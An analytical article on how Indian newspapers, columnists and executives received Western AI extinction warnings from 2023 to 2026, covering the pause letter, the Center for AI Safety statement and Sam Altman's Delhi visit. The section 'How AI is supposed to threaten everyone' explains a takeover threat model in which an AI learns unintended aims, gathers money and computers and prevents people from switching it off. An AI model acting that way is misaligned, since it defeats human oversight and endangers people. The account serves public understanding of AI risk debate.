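# How Indian media and business leaders received Western warnings of human extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

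## The Western warnings and their Indian audience

Since 2023, researchers and company heads in North America and Britain have issued extinction warnings, public statements that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Indian newspapers, broadcasters and technology executives have reported these warnings and argued with them, and much of the argument goes back to two short documents from the spring of 2023. One is the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked for a six-month halt to training the largest AI models. The other is the 2023 extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

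### The letter and the sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said the pause should be public and verifiable. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. It also said that the laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that outside experts should audit compliance.

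The letter gave its reasons as four questions. The first two were about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The third was whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth was whether to risk losing control of civilization. The letter does not use the word "extinction", and an editor could accurately present it as a story about fake news or employment.

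The demand was also narrower than the letter's title suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that ordinary research and the use of products already on the market would continue. The pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power, which very few developers could reach. No Indian company was among them in 2023, so the pause would not have stopped any work in Bengaluru or Hyderabad.

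Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The text leaked before its release date, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. By September the total had passed 30,000, according to the institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).

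The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. Apart from a short preamble, it is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." In the preamble, the Center explained that people in the field found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a public list of signatories would show how many experts shared that concern.

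More than 350 people initially signed the statement, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who share a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award and then head of AI research at Meta, did not, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that no leader from Meta had. The first fifty names include four academics at Chinese institutions and nobody at an Indian one, though the full list is much longer.

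The pause letter made a demand but had few signatures from the leading labs, whereas the heads of those labs signed the statement, which made no demand. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately brief because a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause, but he signed a statement with no technical content. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, gave a less charitable explanation the same day. He thought the missing detail was probably the attraction, because the statement made the technology look powerful and left the labs free to do as they liked. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both documents, but Musk and Wozniak were not on the statement's list of signatories at its release.

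The institute went further in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

### How AI is supposed to threaten everyone

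Neither document explains how the killing would happen, and Roose wrote in his report that researchers sometimes don't explain it either. The usual argument takes two forms.

The first warning begins with the AI labs' goal of building systems that match or beat people at almost any task. Engineers train such a system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its aims line by line, so it can learn aims that score well in training but differ from what its makers intended. In a weak system this is a nuisance. It could be dangerous in a system much more capable than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no one able to switch the system off. Such a system would have reason to acquire money and computers and to prevent people from switching it off, and they might be unable to stop it. People could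 then die because they were in the way, or because the system put the resources they live on to another use.

In the second branch, a person or government uses a capable and obedient system to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute cited a 2022 case in which researchers showed that a drug-discovery model could propose new biochemical weapons.

Both branches appear in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier classifications of AI dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reprints it. One entry covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and another covers people who use AI to build weapons or cause mass harm. Neither entry requires extinction. Nor does the broader term "catastrophic risk", which means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting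 loss of human control, including extinction.

People who reject the first branch of the argument usually doubt that machines will surpass people so widely, that training produces unintended aims that are hard to remove, or that a society which noticed the problem would fail to correct it. Someone can accept all of these claims and still think the outcome is decades away, in which case they disagree more about urgency than about danger.

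### Who reports and who answers in India

The warnings reached India mostly in English. The national English-language dailies, such as The Times of India, Hindustan Times, The Hindu and The Indian Express, reach a minority of the population, but that minority includes most of the officials, engineers and executives who deal with AI. The business papers (The Economic Times, Mint, Business Standard) cover AI mainly in terms of companies, investment and employment. Hindi papers such as Dainik Jagran and Dainik Bhaskar, and regional-language papers such as Eenadu in Telugu and Malayala Manorama in Malayalam, together have far more readers. Television news channels broadcast in all these languages and host conferences where executives and ministers speak.

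The news agencies Press Trust of India (PTI), Asian News International (ANI) and Indo-Asian News Service (IANS) sell reports to newspapers, channels and websites across the country, and Indian outlets also reprint reports from foreign agencies and newspapers. These reprinted reports are called wire copy. An extinction warning on an Indian website may therefore be evidence of little more than the site's subscription to a news service. An editorial, a signed column or an interview with an Indian executive is much better evidence of how people in India received the warning.

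Reporters most often ask three groups of executives. Founders and heads of information technology services firms, such as Infosys and Wipro, write and maintain software for clients, many of them abroad. Start-up founders build products, usually on models from elsewhere and sometimes on smaller models of their own. Investors finance the start-ups. None of these groups trains frontier models, and all of them earn more if Indian and foreign customers adopt AI quickly. Their arguments may still be right, but they have a commercial stake in the question, as do the lab heads who signed the extinction statement.

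At the Indian launch of its Digital News Report 2026, the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, reported that 39% of Indian respondents trust most news most of the time, close to the global average of 37%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share of Indian respondents nervous about AI rose 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while the share excited about it rose 2 points. This nervousness is about AI in general and could come from fear of job losses or deepfakes as easily as from fear of extinction.

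### Three replies

Indian speakers who reject or set aside the warnings have mostly given one of three reasons. Some say that India should focus on using AI to meet present needs and that extinction is a rich country's worry. Others say that frontier labs issue the warnings to gain publicity, favourable rules or an advantage over rivals. A third group says that no credible chain of events leads from present AI to human extinction.

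None of these arguments originated in India. Versions of all three were in print in the United States on the day the extinction statement appeared. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract from data theft, bias and wasted energy. Roose reported the sceptics' view that the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat. Kriti Sharma, an executive at Thomson Reuters, told Meyer that AI could give underserved communities access to justice and health services, and that the discussion should cover more than the risks.

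Sharma's and Bender's arguments both focus on the present, but they lead to different policies. Bender wanted scrutiny of the damage AI companies already do. Speakers who give the development-first reply usually want more AI, sooner, in clinics and schools. Listeners can easily mistake the two arguments for the same complaint about distant risks, though an Indian speaker may well intend only one of them.

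### What anyone has counted

No published count gives the share of Indian coverage that deals with extinction warnings. The closest is a six-country comparison by Allaham and colleagues, who searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into the MIT repository's seven categories. On a test set of 300 harms sorted by hand, GPT-4o scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

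The Indian sample has 1,255 articles from four websites. About three quarters came from two of them, the Times of India (584) and the broadcaster NDTV (371). The figures below are shares of the articles that reported harm, and one article can count in several rows.

| Category of harm | India | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 34.6% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 28.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% |
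| Misinformation | 16.4% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Privacy and security | 15.9% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15.5% | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 14.8% | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8.2% | 9.2% | 10.9% |

The row on system safety, the relevant one here, is weak evidence that Indian outlets were less interested in the subject than American or British ones, even though India's share is lower. Australia's share was 14.4%, slightly below India's, so low figures are not limited to developing countries. Indian articles also tended to mention fewer categories of harm each. The seven category shares add up to about 134% for India, 152% for the United States and 160% for Britain. As a proportion of those totals, system safety makes up roughly 11% of Indian mentions, 13% of American and 12% of British, which removes most of the gap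 between India and Britain.

The safety category is also too broad to measure coverage of extinction warnings. It includes both AI that turns against human goals and chatbots that fail at their job. Mass-casualty misuse, the second branch of the extinction argument, is in a different row with fraud and deepfakes. These totals therefore don't show how many of the 186 Indian articles in the safety row mentioned extinction.

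An earlier study by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 27 countries over the same period and counted "existential risks" separately, defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilization. These appeared in 7.24% of 16,312 articles that reported harm. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share, 9.0%, and Africa the lowest. India supplied nearly half of the Asian articles collected (4,957 before the selection for harm), but the study reports results only by region, so it gives no separate figure for India.

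Even the worldwide figure is somewhat uncertain. In the team's test, GPT-4o caught 95% of the items that human coders had marked as existential, but a quarter of the items it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The model's instructions, which the paper prints in full, also mistakenly give "existential threats" the definition of another category, about unequal access to AI, though the model seems to have followed the label instead of the definition.

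Both studies leave out paywalled articles, which probably excludes much of the business press, and everything in Hindi and the regional languages. Neither distinguishes wire copy from original reporting, and both stop in October 2024, before the Delhi summit of February 2026 and the slowdown debate of that autumn. A blogger's *AI Sentiment Meter* (2025) covers some later months, scoring headlines in five national dailies through 2024 and 2025. The blogger chose the headlines and weights by personal judgement, and the published weights cover jobs, pay, fraud, water and energy, but not extinction. The blogger's impression that coverage was "broadly cautious" and took its cues from abroad may be right, but the score cannot establish it.

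The remaining evidence consists of named articles, columns, interviews and speeches, most of them in English. These sources can show who made an argument and when, and sometimes that several outlets ran the same report. They are not enough to establish whether most of the Indian press dismissed or believed the warnings. The evidence is weakest for Hindi and regional-language television, where a large part of the Indian public gets its news.

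## March to May 2023: how Indian newsrooms reported the two open statements

Indian commentators were dismissing the fear of superintelligence years before the pause letter. In the summer of 2017, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk argued in public about AI "doomsday scenarios", and R. Shashank Reddy, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, responded in Mint that August. In *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, Reddy (2017) wrote that even the best AI systems could do only one thing each. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could not identify a picture of a cat unless engineers reprogrammed it, which would erase its ability to play Go. Reddy thought the general intelligence that worried Musk was possibly decades away, and called the fear of a machine turning on humans in the near future "quite baseless". He concluded that policymakers must not let talk of a "theoretical existential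 risk" distract them from job losses, weapons not intelligent enough to apply the laws of war, and what companies and governments could learn from people's data.

This is an early and fairly careful version of the argument that human extinction from AI is implausible. Reddy twice limited the claim to the near future. But its main premise was a fact about 2017 that was no longer true by March 2023, when a single model, GPT-4, could write code, answer biology questions and draft essays without anyone reprogramming it between tasks. Anyone who had found Reddy reassuring now needed a different reason not to worry. The worries about jobs, weapons and privacy have held up better because they never depended on how far off general intelligence was.

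### The pause letter arrives

The pause letter became news on Wednesday 29 March, a week after the date on it. Some Indian outlets simply passed it on. ThePrint, a Delhi news site, ran the Reuters report by Narayan, Hu and colleagues, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*. The Wire, another Delhi site, printed the letter's text.

*'Profound Risks'* (Fazili, 2023), an explainer by a staff writer at the fact-checking site BOOM, summarised the letter accurately on 30 March, including its questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control. The line under the headline, however, mentioned only job cuts, misinformation and propaganda, so a reader who stopped there could have thought these were Musk's only worries. The article quoted no Indians, and the only person it cited from outside the letter was Sam Altman, on disinformation and cyberattacks.

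DailyO, an opinion site owned by the India Today group, was openly sympathetic to the first statement. "Slowing down tech is taboo," its writer said. "But the tide is changing." Two months later, the site covered the extinction statement with much more suspicion.

### An Indian letter in reply

The most substantial Indian response was another open letter. Its signatories were Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of the government policy body NITI Aayog; Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the software company Zoho; and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software industry think tank iSPIRT. In *India and AI*, Kumar, Vembu and Sharma (2023) warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity and said that every nation, India included, had to find an answer to "this existential question".

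They gave a technical reason for the alarm. They said that earlier models only strung words together from statistics, whereas newer ones could use tools, act, observe the result and change their behaviour, and that the people who built them could not explain what the models did. The three cited nuclear non-proliferation and the restrictions on cloning after Dolly the sheep as evidence that countries can agree on a limit. They called the nuclear agreement "universal", although India, their own country, has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

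They went on to describe economic and social harms, with millions of jobs at risk "almost overnight" and the social order disrupted. They did not explain how AI might kill people or take control from them, and they did not ask anyone in India to press for the pause. They wanted India to use the six months to draw up its own blueprint for AI, which they thought could let a young developing country "pole-vault" over the usual stages of growth. The letter therefore combined the language of an extinction warning with a development programme, and editors could lead with either. ThePrint led with the programme, under the headline *India must have its own AI blueprint, say industry veterans*. Metro Vaartha ran many of the same quotations under the headline *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity*.

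The letter had 749 supporters on the petition site Change.org, while tens of thousands signed the American one. Sharma next wrote an op-ed with Parminder Jeet Singh, published in Hindustan Times on 25 April and titled "An 'Atmanirbhar' AI Will Benefit India" (*atmanirbhar* means self-reliant). The AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites the op-ed in its analysis of Indian industrial policy.

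### Columnists who thought a pause would fail

Several columnists objected to the pause on grounds that fit none of the three usual replies. They said that nobody could stop the technology.

R Jagannathan, editorial director of the magazine Swarajya, made the fullest case in Business Standard on 2 May. Jagannathan (2023) argued in *The race to make humans redundant* that once one company or country has AI, its rivals will feel compelled to use it too. Jagannathan added that the world had failed to stop the atom bomb, chemical weapons and Covid-19, and would fail to stop AI. The column predicted that AI would make most human effort redundant, leaving a few highly skilled people above a mass of gig workers. Most of its advice was therefore about living with the result, through publicly funded platforms that would give drivers and delivery workers a bigger share of the revenue, pensions suited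 to irregular earnings, and more philanthropy.

The point about rivals is serious, because a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. But Jagannathan also conceded that people could slow AI "for a while", and the letter asked only for a six-month slowdown. The historical record is also more mixed than the column suggests, since the bomb spread to only nine countries in almost eighty years. A rule for the few companies capable of the largest training runs is also much easier to police than the ban on "advanced" AI that Jagannathan described.

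A writer from Koan Advisory Group, a technology policy consultancy in Delhi, reached much the same conclusion in ThePrint's *Global policymakers don’t understand AI enough to regulate it*, arguing that a moratorium would be impossible to enforce effectively and a waste of time without a clear plan for using it. The pause letter did outline such a plan. The writer preferred to have companies set up ethics committees and test contentious features in a closed environment, and cited the limits that scientists had placed on their own use of gene editing. That precedent supports a pause at least as much, since it involved researchers around the world holding back.

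In *Why we can't 'pause' AI*, published in The Indian Express, Mehta (2023) described sitting outside a cottage in the Kumaon hills and struggling to choose between the arguments, though the headline suggested a decision against a pause. Sidharth Sreekumar, a product manager at the Economist Intelligence Unit, was more favourable to the proposal in South First's *ChatGPT and the pause before the storm* (2023). Sreekumar doubted the signatories' professed altruism but thought that pausing to review the approach was sensible anyway. The danger in the column's "Pandora's box", though, was "socio-economic chaos". Sreekumar also asked the Indian government for domestic research, rules for companies and audits of its own facial recognition systems.

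### Taking Hinton at his word

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May made a stronger impression on some columnists than the letter had. In *A new fear of AI dawning?*, published in Business Standard, the internet entrepreneur Ajit Balakrishnan compared it to Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, quitting the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s to speak about the dangers of atomic energy. Balakrishnan wrote that people always complain that new machines will take jobs, but this time a co-creator of the technology was raising the alarm, and he thought it might be important to listen.

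Balakrishnan then gave an Indian example of what unsupervised technology can do. In December 1984 about 45 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, killing some 15,000 people and injuring half a million. This is a better comparison than most in the Western coverage, because the deaths came from ordinary negligence, with poor safety procedures in an understaffed plant, and no one had to intend harm. Balakrishnan did not develop the comparison, and the column ends with two ideas that would not have helped in Bhopal. It praises the law that freed internet platforms from liability for their users' posts, and it suggests, perhaps only half seriously, that the government ban the phrase "artificial intelligence" and make everyone say "machine learning".

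Makarand Paranjape, a columnist and former teacher at IIT Delhi, discussed the warnings in two pieces for the weekly Open Magazine. In the first, he quoted the pause letter at length, complained that it never defined AI, and asked whether machines might do to humans what humans did to the Neanderthals. In the second, *Living in the Future*, he set out the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had called in *Time* for a complete shutdown. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Paranjape compared the scenario to the Terminator films but did not dismiss it.

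Paranjape agreed with Reddy that AI did not yet have general intelligence, and then asked, "But for how long?" Reddy had treated this limitation in 2017 as a reason to attend to other things, but it did not reassure Paranjape, who had just been questioning ChatGPT about its feelings. Neither of them examined the inference that Yudkowsky's critics most often dispute, that a machine cleverer than people would kill them.

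In May, V. Anantha Nageswaran, then the Indian government's chief economic adviser, and Aparajita Tripathi took a calmer view in Mint, writing that human beings were survivors and would probably outlive the predicted doomsday scenarios. They were less settled by August, when they recalled that judgement in a second Mint article, *Artificial vs human intelligence* (Nageswaran and Tripathi, 2023), and said that the film *Oppenheimer* had brought back thoughts of an "extinction risk".

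These were all signed opinions, and Business Standard printed a disclaimer saying so under both of its columns. They are not evidence of the papers' own views, which would be found in their unsigned editorials.

### The extinction statement: two agency reports and a sceptic

The 2023 extinction statement reached Indian websites within hours of its release on 30 May. Indo-Asian News Service issued a report that afternoon, which The Siasat Daily ran as *Top AI experts, CEOs issue 22-word warning against ‘risk of extinction’* (2023). The report was datelined New Delhi, but all its material came from outside India: the statement, the Center for AI Safety's explanation of it, and Altman's recent remarks that superintelligence would need "special treatment and coordination", as nuclear energy had. It included no objections.

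Asian News International retold a CNN story under a Washington dateline, and a feed delivered that version to Lokmat Times' site the next evening. The resulting post, *Mitigating risk of extinction from AI should be global priority* (2023), carries a disclaimer at the foot that it was "auto-published" and that no editor had reviewed it.

The copy was nonetheless more balanced than the other agency's. It included CNN's remark that AI experts thought general intelligence was still a long way off. It also included a tweet from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, replying to the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

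On the morning of 31 May, DailyO published an original article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of 'risk of extinction from AI'*, in which Pagad (2023) asked whether the warnings were hype to boost business. Pagad noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had become a trillion-dollar company on the day the statement came out, and that Musk had announced a rival to ChatGPT within a month of signing the pause letter. Both facts show that there was money in AI, which nobody doubted, but they do little to explain why academics signed. Musk was not among the statement's signatories at its release.

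Pagad's technical case came from the economist Gary Smith and the consultant Jeffrey Funk, who argued that ChatGPT predicts likely words without understanding them. Pagad inferred that such programs were unlikely to take over the world. Smith and Funk had written in February, before GPT-4 and both open statements, so they were not answering the signatories, who feared later and more capable systems. Pagad also reported the distraction complaint, but not Hendrycks's answer to it. Unlike the two agency reports, Pagad's article described what the Center thought might go wrong, including AI weapons and the concentration of power in a few hands. Pagad closed by asking whether this was a bubble or another ignored warning, like those before Covid-19.

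| Item (2023) | Origin | Voices included | Any Indian? | Reply to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazili, BOOM, 30 March | Staff explainer | Pause letter, Altman | No | None |
| The Siasat Daily, 30 May | Agency copy (IANS) | Center for AI Safety, Altman | No | None |
| Lokmat Times, 31 May | Agency copy (ANI), from CNN | Hendrycks, Hinton | No | General AI is a long way off |
| Pagad, DailyO, 31 May | Original | Hendrycks, OpenAI, Smith and Funk, a Turing laureate who did not sign | No | Self-interest, implausibility, distraction from present harms |

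None of the four articles, original or agency copy, quotes anyone speaking from India. Four English-language web articles are too few to show what was typical, and the table doesn't record whether reporters tried to reach Indian researchers and got no reply. But it does show that scepticism, like alarm, could come from abroad, since the critics Pagad cited were all Western.

Opinion pieces over the following weeks were similar. In *If we’re going to label AI an ‘extinction risk’* (2023), published in The Hindu on 5 June, a professor of AI wanted the signatories to clarify how extinction could happen. A writer in The Wire Science was worried by the statement, "but not for the reasons the signatories imagine". DT Next, in Chennai, ran *The true threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times essay by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. Before either statement, Digital Planet's *Look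 at AI, not ChatGPT* (2023), an Indian Express op-ed of 15 March, had already argued that India should look past the excitement to more useful kinds of AI. It reminded readers that an AI system had raised the first alert about the new virus in Wuhan.

### Television and its artificial newsreaders

The most visible AI story on Indian television that spring was Sana, a computer-generated anchor. Kalli Purie, vice-chairperson of the India Today Group, introduced Sana at the group's conclave on 18 March, the date on the India Today post that LatestLY (2023) reproduced. MediaNews4U's *Kalli Purie launches Aaj Tak’s first AI anchor Sana* (2023) quoted Purie describing the bot as "bright, gorgeous, ageless, tireless" and "totally under my control". In a letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked whether humans should risk losing control of their civilization.

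Sana was to present short news updates several times a day on the Hindi channel Aaj Tak. At the end of March, the same week the pause letter made news, BW Marketing World (2023) announced Sana's debut as co-host of *Black & White*, Sudhir Chaudhary's nine o'clock programme. It is unknown whether Chaudhary or any other prime-time anchor discussed the letter, or the extinction statement in May, on air. Sana's launch did start an argument about AI in journalism. In *India: AI journalism sparks concern*, Krishnan (2023) reported for the German broadcaster DW in April that the bot had raised eyebrows and set off a discussion about the future of news broadcasting.

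Other channels followed with their own AI presenters. Odisha Television launched the multilingual Lisa on 9 July, according to afaqs!'s *OTV launches Odisha's first AI news anchor 'Lisa'* (2023), and the Kannada channel Power TV introduced Soundarya. BestMediaInfo's *Kalli Purie and AI anchor Sana introduce five regional AI anchors* (2023) reported that Purie and Sana introduced five more on 5 October, including SAIli for Marathi viewers, AIshwarya for Hindi and NAIna for Bhojpuri.

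## June 2023: Sam Altman's visit and the “hopeless” remark

Sam Altman came to Delhi on 7 June 2023, about a week after signing the 2023 extinction statement, so Indian journalists and executives could question one of its signatories in person. India was one of six countries on his tour that week. The visit is best known, though, for an answer he gave about start-ups, which had nothing to do with AI's dangers. The order of events and Altman's own words suggest that wounded national pride did less to distract from the extinction warning than it might seem.

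### Wednesday: Kant and The Economic Times

Altman met Amitabh Kant on 7 June. Kant was India's chief negotiator, or "sherpa", for the G20 group of large economies, which India chaired that year. Entrepreneur India's *AI Posterboy In Town* (2023) reproduced Kant's tweet about the meeting. In the tweet, Kant congratulated Altman on ChatGPT and said they had discussed how emerging economies could use generative AI to improve people's lives. He did not mention danger or regulation there.

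Later that day Altman spoke at an event held by The Economic Times. Inc42's *Why Did The Father Of ChatGPT Say Humans Aren’t Special?* lists senior bureaucrats and the heads of the start-ups Razorpay, Unacademy and MapmyIndia among the guests. Satyan Gajwani, vice-chairman of the media company Times Internet, interviewed Altman.

The extinction question came up in the conversation, which The Economic Times released as a podcast, The Morning Brief's *The Economic Times Conversations with Sam Altman, CEO, OpenAI*. Its chapter list has an entry at 14 minutes titled "Is the threat real - Will robots make humans extinct?" Less than three minutes later, the conversation moved on to multilingual products. Regulation took up about seven minutes of a recording that runs for more than an hour. Sanyal and Lele's report for Business Standard, *India could lead global conversations around AI regulation*,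 opened with Altman's remark that OpenAI was trying to build a tool and not a creature, which may have been part of his reply on extinction.

In his starkest warning, Altman answered a question about ethical guidelines by saying that the world should come together and that "this is an existential risk", according to BOOM's *'Some Jobs Are Going To Go'*. If governments did not "get their act together", he said, OpenAI would try to get willing companies to cooperate. He wanted a system to audit and license developers, with safety tests before release, and he thought India could use its G20 presidency to start the international conversation. The start-up news site Inc42 led with the existential risk in *AI An Existential Risk, Need Global Laws To Regulate The Space*, while BOOM had the same quotation but led with jobs.

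The audience and interviewer questioned Altman's motives more than his warning. Someone raised the usual self-interest objection, asking whether he wanted strict rules to suppress future competitors. Patel (2023), in *India should take lead on global AI regulations, OpenAI's Altman says*, reported his answer, "The only regulation we're calling for is on people like ourselves." But an Indian start-up that grew large enough to rival OpenAI would then need a licence too, and OpenAI would probably have had one for years. Any rule aimed at the most capable systems would have this effect, whoever proposed it, so we can't tell from it whether Altman was sincere.

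Altman was vague about what might go wrong. He said he lost most sleep over the "hypothetical idea" that OpenAI had already done something very bad by launching ChatGPT, because the system might contain something complicated that its makers had missed. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says he worries making ChatGPT was 'something really bad'* focused on that remark. He also said people were paying too little attention to AI systems that could persuade individuals one at a time. He did not explain in either remark how AI could kill everyone, and the written reports of the evening contain no such explanation. He perhaps came closest to the subject when Kunal Shah, founder of the payments company CRED, asked what working on AI had taught him about people. Altman replied that humans might not be special in intelligence but were "incredibly important", and that he deeply hoped "we preserve all of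 that".

### Thursday: Modi and the students

Altman met Prime Minister Narendra Modi on Thursday morning. The public accounts of the meeting come from the two men, and Altman's is fuller. Afterwards, at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT-Delhi), he said they had discussed India's opportunities and the need for global regulation "to prevent some of the downsides from happening". Communications Today's *OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman meets PM Modi*, reposted from the business channel CNBC-TV18, described regulation as one of the key points of the meeting. Deccan Herald reported Altman as saying that he and Modi had discussed AI's dangers as well as its uses.

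Altman tweeted about India's "incredible tech ecosystem" and how the country could benefit from AI. Modi's reply, which the Prime Minister's Office (2023) reposted on its website, called AI's potential "vast" and welcomed collaborations that would speed up India's digital transformation. Neither man mentioned danger in his tweets. Altman may have talked to Modi about extinction, but neither said so in public.

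An audience member at IIIT-Delhi asked whether the builders of powerful models shouldn't regulate themselves. Altman replied that OpenAI already did, and had spent almost eight months making sure GPT-4 was safe to release, but that the world should not leave the matter entirely to companies. Deccan Herald's account of the session opens with Altman saying that AI is not dangerous and ends with him saying that nobody can overlook its dangers. The paper paraphrased both statements, so the contradiction may come from the reporter rather than Altman.

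### "Totally hopeless", and "try anyway"

Altman made the controversial remark at the Economic Times event, in answer to a question from Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice-president for India and South East Asia. Anandan was then managing director of Peak XV Partners, the venture capital firm formerly called Sequoia Capital India. He asked whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which other products run. According to Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT*, he described a team with "three super-smart engineers" and "not 100, but USD 10 million each", and asked where it "could actually build something truly substantial". NDTV's version of the question (2023) doesn't mention the engineers or the money.

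NDTV and Business Today quote Altman's answer in identical words. "The way this works is we're going to tell you," he said, "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He continued, "you shouldn't try, and it's your job to like try anyway", and added, "And I believe both of those things. I think it is pretty hopeless."

Altman was partly describing a custom in which the established company tells newcomers to give up and they ignore it. But he also meant the discouragement seriously, and it was hard to dispute given the sums involved. A Reuters report of the event, which The Hindu carried, put OpenAI's funding from Microsoft at $10 billion, a thousand times the $10 million that Altman later said he had been asked about.

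Inshorts' *Totally hopeless but it's your job to try* kept both halves of Altman's remark in a headline of ordinary length. Business Today's *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI* (Dixit, 2023) dropped the encouragement. It also referred to the whole of India instead of a small start-up, and to training any model like ChatGPT instead of competing with OpenAI. The last change matters most, since a team can build a useful model without overtaking the market leader. Dixit's article did print Altman's full answer.

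The remark got harsher in later retellings. By September, Wadhwa and Gupta (2023) had written in *Silicon Valley’s elites can’t be trusted with the future of AI*, an opinion piece for the American magazine Fortune, that Altman told an Indian audience in January that "the country was not capable of building a ChatGPT". They got both the month and the remark wrong. In *Breaking myths about India's AI capabilities* (2025), for Hindustan Times, Vivek Wadhwa quoted "totally hopeless" but not "try anyway", and wrote that Altman had bluntly advised Indian engineers not to compete. When Altman returned to India in 2025, the trade site Storyboard18 described the remark more accurately, as one about small teams with limited budgets.

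### Gurnani, Anandan and Bhagat reply

C. P. Gurnani, then chief executive of the IT services company Tech Mahindra, tweeted on 9 June that Altman had called it "pretty hopeless" for Indian companies to compete. "From one CEO to another," he wrote, "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED." Altman replied the next day that this was "really taken out of context". He said the question had been about competing with $10 million, and that he had still said to try. He thought the better question was what a start-up could do that nobody had done before, and he had "no doubt" that Indian start-ups would find something. Gurnani thanked him for the clarification.

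To show that Tech Mahindra was ready for the challenge, Gurnani told Business Today about a content-writing product from around 2015, a chatbot, and a set of AI tools for corporate clients. These are applications, so they did little to rebut Altman's point, which was about training foundation models. Anandan took Altman's answer more lightly. He thanked Altman, repeated the part about trying anyway, said that 5,000 years of Indian entrepreneurship were a reason never to underestimate the Indian entrepreneur, and wrote, "We do intend to try."

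The novelist and columnist Chetan Bhagat thought the indignant executives were the problem. In *Sam Altman isn't totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation*, Bhagat (2023) mentioned the $10 million and included both halves of Altman's answer, though he put quotation marks around what was clearly a paraphrase. He agreed with Altman, but for reasons Altman had not given. Bhagat wrote that Indian companies cannot innovate because juniors must defer to their bosses, society reveres the past, people distrust scientific questioning, investors prefer copies of Western start-ups, and the country does not tolerate all opinions. Some of this may be true of Indian business, but it doesn't explain why a team with $10 million can't catch a company with $10 billion, since a team in California with the same budget would have had the same difficulty.

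Gurnani, Anandan and Bhagat disagreed about whether India could compete, but all three assumed that competing would be good. In their published replies, none of them mentioned the risk that Altman had called existential at the same event.

### The minister and the "United Nations of AI"

In May, before Altman arrived, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state for electronics and information technology, gave the clearest official answer to his call for global oversight. Chandrasekhar called Altman "obviously a smart man" but said India had smart brains too, with its own views on guardrails. If there was eventually a "United Nations of AI", he said, "more power to it", but India would still do what was right for its own *digital nagriks* (digital citizens).

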